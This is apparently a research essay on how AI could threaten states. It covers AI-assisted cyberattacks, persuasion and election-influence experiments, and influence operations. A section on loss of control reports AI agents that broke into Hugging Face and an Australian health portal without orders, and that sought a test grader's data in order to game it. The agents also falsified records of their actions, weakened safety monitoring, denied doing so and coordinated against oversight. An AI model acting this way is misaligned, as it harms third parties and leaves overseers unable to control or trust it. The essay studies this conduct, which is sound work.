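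Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that this is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has not named the attackers, the tools or the methods. If Burnham is right, AI has helped disrupt an important public service, though the department caused most of the disruption by switching systems off before the intruder could go further.

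That was probably the right decision. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, says that public networks are so interconnected and full of old systems that disconnecting them can be the only safe option when nobody knows how far an intruder has got. An attacker might therefore shut down a service for a week without reaching the systems that run it. If attempts become very easy to make, governments will have to get better at isolating one part of a network while the rest keeps running.

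Hackers also breached an unclassified American intelligence system in November. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). The breach is further evidence that governments are vulnerable, but it is not evidence about AI unless investigators find that the hackers used it.

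Such attacks appear to be becoming more common in Britain. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Serious attacks were also increasing before the newest models existed. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to The Independent's *Prepare to work without IT at all, warns UK cyber chief* (2025).

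The NCSC says the recent attackers exploited old weaknesses and did only what ordinary hackers could do. Their attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. So far, real-world attackers seem to be using AI to do familiar things more often, although tests show that the best models can already do more than that.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

An AI model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for developers. The offence–defence balance describes which side a capability helps more, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders. They compare it with earlier automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. Developers used fuzzers to find and fix flaws in their own software, although the tools could also have greatly helped hackers. By August 2023, Google's free fuzzing service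 had helped fix more than 10,000 security flaws in about 1,000 open-source projects.

A simple model shows when this comparison should hold. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them independently, and defenders get a share *q* of their fixes installed in time. The number of flaws that attackers know about and can still use is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p* × *q*)

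The table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every fix is installed | Usable flaws if 40% of fixes are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 58 |

If every fix is installed, better tools help attackers at first and then defenders, because eventually few flaws remain that only attackers know about. If defenders install fewer than half of their fixes in time, better tools help attackers however good the tools become. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is therefore persuasive for a browser that updates itself overnight, but much less so for a power station. The model is crude because both sides may use the same AI and find the same flaws, which would help whichever side looked first.

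Another limit of the comparison is that a fuzzer only finds a fault, and a person must then work out whether it is useful. GPT-6.2 Astra went from a bare starting point to an administrator's credential with no human help. Attackers therefore save skilled labour at every stage, including those where defenders have no equivalent of a patch.

Faster attacks make the problem worse because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw before everyone has installed the patch. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from known flaws that many users had not yet patched. A ministry that installs patches within 20 days is safe if attackers need 30 days to build an attack, but it is exposed for up to 19 days if AI cuts that time to one day. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, which is hard for a tax office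 that has to check that a rushed patch won't stop it collecting taxes.

Old and industrial systems are the hardest to protect. Water companies and power stations use some equipment for decades, can rarely stop it for an update, and may find that its manufacturer no longer makes patches. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, or taking them offline, but that can take years and a lot of money. Industrial plants do have some protection. They differ from one another, so an attack on one may not work on another, and many have mechanical safety devices and staff who can run them by hand.

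Defenders have usually had an advantage because they can see their own source code and attackers often can't. That advantage is shrinking, since Mythos Preview could work out how to attack software even without the source code. Ministries never benefited much from this advantage, because they buy most of their software and depend on the supplier to fix it.

Early access to the best models could give defenders a lead. About 200 vetted organisations, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to Mythos Preview while the public had none, so that they could repair widely used software first. But hospitals and town councils still have to install the repairs. The models' safeguards can also hinder defenders, because a request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco's security research group says this slows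 the response to live incidents. Cisco sells security products, but the complaint is plausible.

Over the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than it helps the institutions with the oldest systems and smallest security teams, including much of local government and many hospitals. Meanwhile, well-maintained software could become safer than ever.

### Why hacking rarely decides political outcomes

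Even very successful hackers have seldom changed what a government does. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offers an explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers depend on secretly turning an opponent's own systems against it. They want to act quickly, cause serious effects and control the outcome, but Maschmeyer argues that improving one of these usually worsens the others. Hurried operations tend to be weak or go wrong, while powerful and precise ones take months of study, during which the victim may discover them.

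Russia's operations against Ukraine are his main evidence. In December 2015, after at least six months inside the networks of three electricity companies, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it by hand within about six hours. A year later, a more sophisticated attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused far more damage, but its makers lost control of it. It spread around the world, cost companies billions of dollars and hit Russian firms too. None of these operations made Ukraine give up its independence or its ties with the West.

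In a 2019 study, Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyberattacks and fighting in eastern Ukraine and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Russia eventually tried to achieve its aims by invading with conventional forces.

Cyberattacks came closer to disabling the government in Costa Rica than in Ukraine. In April and May 2022, the criminal gang Conti attacked more than two dozen public bodies, crippled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems for weeks, and threatened to overthrow the government if it did not pay. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. Importers had to file paper forms, and many teachers were paid late or too little. The government refused to pay, stayed in office and slowly rebuilt its systems. Conti could severely disrupt the state, but it had no way to take over the work of governing.

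These cases are good evidence about attacks by human hackers, whose numbers and time were limited. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. It is unclear whether a large enough increase would overcome the limits that Maschmeyer describes.

### What cheap, fast and parallel attacks could change

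A thousand runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at $168 each, would cost $168,000, excluding the attacker's computers and staff. Many governments spend more than that on a single missile. A lack of money or skilled labour would no longer prevent a hostile state from attacking every ministry, bank and power company in a country at once.

Speed could also weaken the trade-off between power and secrecy. If defenders have a 1% chance each day of noticing any given intrusion, one that takes 180 days to prepare has a chance of 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%, of staying hidden. Fifty intrusions that take one day each have a chance of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of all staying hidden. A hasty intruder would be easier to notice, so the daily risk would be higher than 1%. At 5% a day, the chance that all fifty stay hidden falls to about 8%. AISI's test did not measure how well a fast AI can avoid detection, which is therefore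 one of its most important gaps.

AI seems least likely to fix the control part of the trilemma. Anyone would struggle to supervise thousands of simultaneous operations, and agents have already broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. Malware that spread to the attacker's own hospitals, or to a nuclear-armed third country, could harm the attacker more than it helped. This risk would deter a state that cared about it but might not deter a terrorist group.

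AI could change cyberattacks most by making the damage last longer. States have survived cyberattacks because they recover and the attackers then need months to get back in. If recovery takes *R* days and breaking in again takes *B* days, a service is down for a fraction *R*/(*R* + *B*) of the time. With ten days to recover and 180 to break in again, that is about 5%. If AI cuts the 180 days to five, it is 67%, and the government would have to run the service on paper. This assumes that attackers can always find another way in. If the government used the same AI to find and close the remaining holes after each attack, *B* would rise again.

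A break in widely used encryption would be worse than many separate intrusions, because banks, ministries and armies all depend on the same few methods and could take years to replace them. The NSA warned in December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. No government has reported an attack of this kind.

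A state whose networks were down most of the time would still have its army, police and territory, and its people would have a strong reason to unite against the attacker. To rule the country, the attacker would need people inside it. Cyberattacks are therefore most dangerous when they support a force that is already moving. An hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army used. The army had other means of communication and kept fighting.

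A coup could depend more on timing than a war does. On the night Yoon declared martial law, South Korea's opposition leader used a livestream to call people to parliament, and lawmakers had three hours to gather and vote. If a plotter had cut off the country's phones and internet for those three hours, the outage might have done more political damage than the weeks of disruption in Costa Rica.

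## Disinformation and persuasion

AI that persuaded people on a large scale could change what officials and the public want, which hackers can't do by stopping a ministry's computers. That could weaken elections, courts and tax offices, which work only as long as most people accept their decisions. In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. In experiments AI now beats very good human persuaders, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds almost no sign of this in real politics.

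### Four different problems

People use "disinformation" loosely for false content, persuasive conversation, coordinated fake accounts and the loss of shared trust in evidence. These do different kinds of damage, and evidence about one is often of little use for assessing the others.

False content, such as a fake video or document, does the most harm when nobody has time to check it. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them to save their vote for November. A forged recording could mislead a court, and a fake health warning could scare people away from a vaccine during an epidemic.

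A chatbot can persuade someone without saying anything false. It can answer their objections one after another until they change their mind about a candidate, a tax or a public health order. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes such persuasion from manipulation, which deceives people rather than giving them reasons they can inspect and reject.

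Coordinated fake accounts make an opinion look more popular than it is. In 2017 the American telecoms regulator asked for public comments on its internet rules and received about 22 million, of which nearly 18 million were fake, according to New York's attorney general. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had come first. Suspicion alone was enough to void the vote, though people still dispute how much the campaign achieved.

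Shared trust in evidence can collapse just because people know that good fakes exist, even if no fake ever convinces anyone. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash would not confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he is a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument. If jurors began to accept it, a prosecutor with a video of a minister taking a bribe might no longer have a case, and a losing candidate could dismiss any recording of an honest vote count as fake.

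### AI against champion debaters

The best evidence on persuasive conversation comes from Britain. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

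AI moved people by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
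| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

The AI won mainly because it was fast. Its average reply was 294 words and took less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

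Other experiments support the finding that AI persuades mainly through facts, or things that look like facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, AI persuaded people far less when researchers told it to avoid evidence and counterarguments. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Labels don't seem to reduce persuasion much either. According to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, the views of 1,601 Americans shifted by nearly 10 points on average after they read AI-written policy arguments, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

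AI can also change what people do. In the fourth British experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. But giving away part of a pound is a much smaller decision than changing a vote.

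When Hackenburg and his co-authors asked people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The follow-up on donations found no lasting effect from either AI or the human persuaders.

All these participants had agreed to have the conversation, and most people do not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

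Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. That is near the smallest shift an experiment of this size can detect. A single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have an open conversation.

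### From a conversation to an election result

Suppose that 2% of voters have a conversation with the 21-point effect. Average opinion in the electorate then shifts by

0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points

If every changed opinion became a changed vote, 0.42% of voters would switch sides. The margin between two candidates would change by 0.84 points, since each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 points, so even a change this small in the margin could decide a very close election.

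In practice the effect would be much smaller. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group, found that 36% to 42% of the effect it measured remained after a month. At that rate, 0.15 to 0.18 points would remain here. If the opposing campaign used the same technology equally well, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

Opinions about candidates are also harder to change than opinions about an economic policy. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments around three national elections. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote, but only about one in 25 did in the United States. At the American rate, conversations with 2% of voters would switch 0.08% of votes, again before any of the effect fades. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, warned that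 intentions are not the same as votes.

Getting even 2% of voters to talk to an AI can be difficult. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a candidate in West Virginia whose campaign sent 23,000 texts inviting people to chat with an AI. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with it. A Democratic firm sent over 3 million texts and got about 35,000 conversations, or 1.2%. At those rates, a campaign that texted every voter once would still reach less than 2% of them. The people who reply may also be unusually interested in politics, and some of them already support the candidate.

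AI makes persuasion cheaper. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuading a voter with AI, including the cost of reaching them. Simon reports the estimate as $48 to $75, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. Reversing a lead of 12,000 votes, about the size of Biden's in Georgia in 2020, requires at least 6,000 voters to switch sides. Persuading that many would cost about $290,000 to $450,000 with AI, compared with $600,000 by ordinary methods. Campaigns in close states already spend far more than that, so a lack of money is not what stops them from persuading another 6,000 people.

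### What happened in real elections

Nobody has shown that AI-generated fakes have decided a national election. In December 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. The fakes have become more convincing since then, but their effect on elections has not changed much. Catherine Connolly won Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 with 63% of the vote, even though a fake news broadcast days earlier had shown her withdrawing from the race.

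The American midterms of November 2026 were a larger test. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million, mostly on behalf of Republicans. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, also a Democrat, drawing on a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. Tadepalli adds that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

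This is weaker evidence than it looks. Political ads have never moved many votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an average effect of 0.7 percentage points on vote choice, which a four-point polling error would hide. Some of the ads were also not deceptive. Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (2026) found that some used AI only to improve the picture. UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026) reports a suggestion from New York University researchers that such ads are better at raising money and getting supporters to vote than at changing minds. The midterms show that fake video is not overwhelmingly effective, but they hardly tested persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found such conversation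 more effective than standard campaign ads in experiments with 19,145 people.

Foreign governments have had trouble finding an audience for online influence campaigns. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from one another before the midterms, according to the analysis firm Graphika. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence campaigns that used its models, and grades the campaigns' impact on a six-point scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* notes that none of the five campaigns in the 2024 report scored above 2.

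In October 2026 OpenAI reported the first influence operation it had rated a 5. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* explains that Russian operators had set up a research centre to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They hired local staff who apparently did not know whom they were working for. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes their most successful trick. By the operators' own account, they posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. Polish media reported on one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

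A separate Iranian campaign scored 4, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. It invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that the campaign's AI-written social media comments drew little response.

Tadepalli calls such campaigns hilariously ineffective, but he relies on the 2024 report, and the Russian campaign is a counterexample. Still, that campaign isn't a strong example of AI persuasion, because the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and to find events they could falsely take credit for. They succeeded because real employees, schools and newspapers passed their story on. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and a careful intelligence service could run an open-weight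 model on its own computers, where no AI company would see it.

### Swarms of AI personas

In 2025 Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned about a more capable kind of fake account in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*. Older bots repeat one another's messages, which makes them easy to find. In a swarm, each AI persona would have its own character and memory, join a real community, talk to its members for months, and learn what persuades them. By coordinating, the personas might convince people in a town's online group that most of their neighbours no longer trusted the vote count, when many of those supposed neighbours were AI personas. They would not need very good arguments, because people are often swayed by what everyone around them seems to think.

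AI persuasion already works in some settings. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) recounts how researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts on a Reddit debate forum using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The accounts changed people's minds more often than 98% of human users did. They also made false claims freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public outcry. The forum was an easy target because its members post their views to hear opposing arguments.

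Critics doubt that a swarm would find an audience. Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence campaigns for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not get their material in front of people in a credible way. The Russian network Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X around the midterms and used over 1,000 bots to promote them, but there is no sign that it affected the result. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

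These examples are mostly of crude bots, and a good swarm would be hard to notice. But the lack of visible swarms isn't evidence that they are working. Platforms could test for them more fairly by picking accounts at random in politically active groups and checking how many belong to real people. Current models could probably do what the warning describes, but until someone runs such checks regularly, there is no good evidence that anyone has done it on a scale that matters to a state.

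The thousands of personas in a swarm share servers, payments and habits because one operator runs them, so a platform that finds a few may be able to find the rest. Small groups are easier for a swarm to join and influence than national debates because they have fewer members. Fifty personas would have little effect on a national election, but they could dominate a power-line consultation that only 200 residents answer.

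### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Current models can already draw on more facts than any debater and write much faster, yet they shifted people's views by only 14 points on a 100-point scale. An ASI might not do much better if the limit is how far listeners will change their minds.

The British data give some support to this view. Persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4.2 points. Gaining another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, which would fill more than 5,000 words across six replies at the same number of words per claim. Most people would need over 20 minutes to read that, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The calculation is rough, since a more capable system might choose better claims or need fewer words for each,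 but it suggests that people's reading speed will soon limit AI's main advantage so far, which is its speed.

Tailoring the message is not an obvious way round this. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found little evidence that customised messages or a conversation persuaded people much more than one generic message. The larger experiment by Hackenburg's group also found that personalising had little effect, but in that experiment a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message.

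But these experiments measured the effect of a 15-minute argument between strangers, and human persuaders have achieved far more over longer periods. In 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, most of them after drinking poison on his orders. He had spent years cutting them off from their families and making them depend on him. A ceiling of about 14 points for one conversation therefore doesn't imply a similar ceiling for a relationship, and an AI could maintain thousands of relationships at once without fatigue.

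Jones also illustrates how narrow such influence is. Most people who met him did not join, and he needed control over his followers' daily lives to keep those who did. Linch, who counts deception and relationship-building as persuasion, guesses that today's AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. Greater intelligence would probably help an AI most in finding the few people open to extreme influence and working on them patiently, and much less in changing the minds of millions of busy people.

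### Advisers and officials

A chatbot that people use for advice already has their attention. Hackenburg and his co-authors point out that if all campaigns have access to equally good AI, power may go to the companies that supply it, because they decide what their models can be used to argue for.

The political leanings that models pick up by accident do not seem to matter much. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, chatbots that only gave information had no detectable effect on people's views, while those instructed to argue for a side did. Deliberate covert persuasion is more worrying. If half of all voters used one company's chatbot and it moved each of them by the one point that Velez and colleagues measured, average opinion would shift by 0.5 points. That is slightly more than the 0.42 points from open conversations with 2% of voters, and the company would not need to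 text anyone.

The plan would still be risky because outsiders can ask a model the same political question thousands of times and look for a slant, staff might leak the instructions, and users could switch to a competitor. These safeguards are much weaker in a country where the government controls the only permitted chatbot. Teaching people about AI may also help, as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, but a lesson about chatbots in general may not protect someone from one they have trusted for years.

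Persuading a few officials could do more damage than moving public opinion by half a point. Criminals already try something similar by impersonating people their victims trust. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. In 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. The State Department said the attempts failed and were not very sophisticated.

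An institution's vulnerability to persuasion depends on how many people must agree to an act. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of talking any given official into a harmful act, and each official decides independently. If any one of 20 officials could do the damage alone, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the AI instead needs a majority of nine judges, the chance is about one in 30,000. Officials could also report the approach, which makes repeated attempts dangerous for whoever is behind them.

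The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the judges reach their views independently. If all nine ask the same AI system to summarise the evidence, a slant in the summary reaches all of them, and they won't discover it by discussing the case. A court could require the judges to read the main documents themselves or to use systems from different companies, but it would lose some of the time it adopted AI to save.

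## AI systems acting against a state without orders

An AI system could harm a state without being told to, by pursuing a goal in a way that its makers did not intend and could not stop in time. Researchers call this loss of control. It was only hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents broke into several organisations without orders, including a government health service. The damage was limited, and most of what the agents did looks like overly persistent attempts to finish a task. A far more capable agent that behaved the same way could do great harm.

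### How a harmless goal could become dangerous

Suppose a tax office tells an AI system to clear its backlog of appeals by the end of the year. Auditors keep pausing the system to check its decisions, and each pause makes the deadline harder to meet. If clearing the backlog is the system's only goal, it has a reason to prevent the pauses, get more computing power and stop anyone from switching it off, even if it has no hostility towards the auditors.

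The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, turned this into a general argument. Nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and the ability to keep running. A capable system would therefore tend to seek all three, whatever its final goal, and would come into conflict with people who stood in the way.

In a simplified example, a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten outcomes, there is a 90% chance that staying on is the right choice. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for a class of simple decision problems.

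The argument's weak point is its assumption that every goal is equally likely. Developers shape a model's goals by training it on human writing and then rewarding it for being helpful, following instructions and stopping when told to. The result may be a set of habits rather than a single goal that the model pursues above everything else. Gaining power also takes time and effort, so an agent with an hour to fix a spreadsheet gains nothing by taking over a data centre first, even if a data centre would be useful for almost anything.

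Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. These objections refute the claim that any sufficiently capable AI must seek power, but trained systems still might, because training also rewards success, and an agent sometimes succeeds more easily with access nobody gave it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

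In the best-documented case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards in July 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

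OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. By 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected, and none of the victims it names is a government.

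The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that required them to break into software in a particular way, which was impossible for many of the tasks. Most of the agents already had the correct answer through a shortcut. But they had concluded from a published description of the test that a grader would reject answers reached in the wrong way, so they attacked a company for several days, looking for information about the grader on other people's computers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an answer was reached.

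This is a fairly good test of the argument about intermediate goals, because these were real systems after ordinary training. A trivial final goal led them to seek power over other people's machines. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their written reasoning, 97 sought information about the grader or access to it, and 66 also had a broader interest in getting credentials or infrastructure. METR used AI to sort the motives and had little time to check the results. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access that might be useful to the group.

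Some of this evidence also supports the objectors. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents sought unauthorised access mainly when they could not complete a task honestly, which suggests that developers can prevent much of this behaviour by rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to do so, and the training will need to work well because managers and ministers set impossible tasks quite often.

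The agents showed much less self-preservation than a simple reading of the argument would predict. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs, because the results might help the others. One concluded that its chances were already close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." A defender of the argument can reply that survival is only a means, so an agent should give it up when that serves the goal better. This reply is consistent, but it makes the prediction harder to test.

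The agents' scruples rarely changed what they did. Many noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, and another vetoed the plan as manipulative, although both were using computers that agents had broken into. More than 90% of the agents that were already in contact when the attack started soon joined it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

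METR's account has serious limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also asked for an analysis of only a short period, which ended before the agents took over its research cluster. Nobody asked METR to find out whether the agents would have done something worse if it had helped their score.

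OpenAI argues that its normal protections would have made a great difference. In later tests, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. That would have been far better, but each main breakthrough came from a single agent, which then shared it.

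### A health portal and nineteen other cases

An AI agent can enter a government system without orders. An OpenAI agent did so in June 2026, when it breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

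By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, when OpenAI was starting to train several new research models, so some of the cases may have a common cause. The rate of misbehaviour can't be calculated without knowing how many times the agents ran. The number of cases also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish, so a company that reported none would not necessarily have safer agents.

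Even a very low rate of break-ins by AI agents could produce regular incidents. As a hypothetical example, if one run in ten million ended in a break-in and the world's agents completed 100 million runs a day, there would be ten break-ins daily. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". In a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures combine in unforeseen ways, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson thinks damaging AI accidents may become a lasting condition, with costs ranging from millions to billions of dollars, mostly below the level of a national catastrophe.

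### Persistence or an independent goal

A persistent agent keeps trying to finish its assigned job by means nobody allowed, whereas an agent with an independent goal would pursue something that outlasts the job. To tell them apart, an investigator can cancel the job and see whether the agent stops, or check whether the same aim appears in unrelated jobs. It also helps to know whom the agent is deceiving, since an agent trying only to pass a test has reason to fool the grader, while one with its own plans has reason to fool its developers.

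Most of the evidence from July points to persistence. The agents worked hard on falsifying records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. However, the agents' reasoning about these falsifications concerned the automated grader. Attempts to hide from people were rare and weak, such as one agent giving a malicious file a boring description.

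The agents' loyalty to the group is harder to explain this way, because an agent that gives up its own score to benefit strangers is doing more than persisting at its task. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One stopped because it had no authority to interfere with Hugging Face's systems, then resumed when another agent posted an approval that it had no right to give. OpenAI thinks this behaviour grew out of training in which models learned to work as a team. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards a goal that nobody had given the group.

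Two later cases are also ambiguous. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. One would expect a false denial both from an agent with something to hide and from a model that has learned to give answers people like.

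The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. If the problem is persistence, developers can reward agents for giving up. If an agent had a goal of its own, the same training might only teach it to look more cooperative. Companies also have an interest in concluding that an agent had no goal of its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. According to the critic, Anthropic attributed the incidents to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, then later retreated from the letter. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

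Persistence in an assigned task could by itself endanger a state if the AI agent were capable enough. A superintelligent system that had to protect one country's power grid might decide to disable a neighbour's army because the army could attack the grid.

### Whether an AI can be deterred

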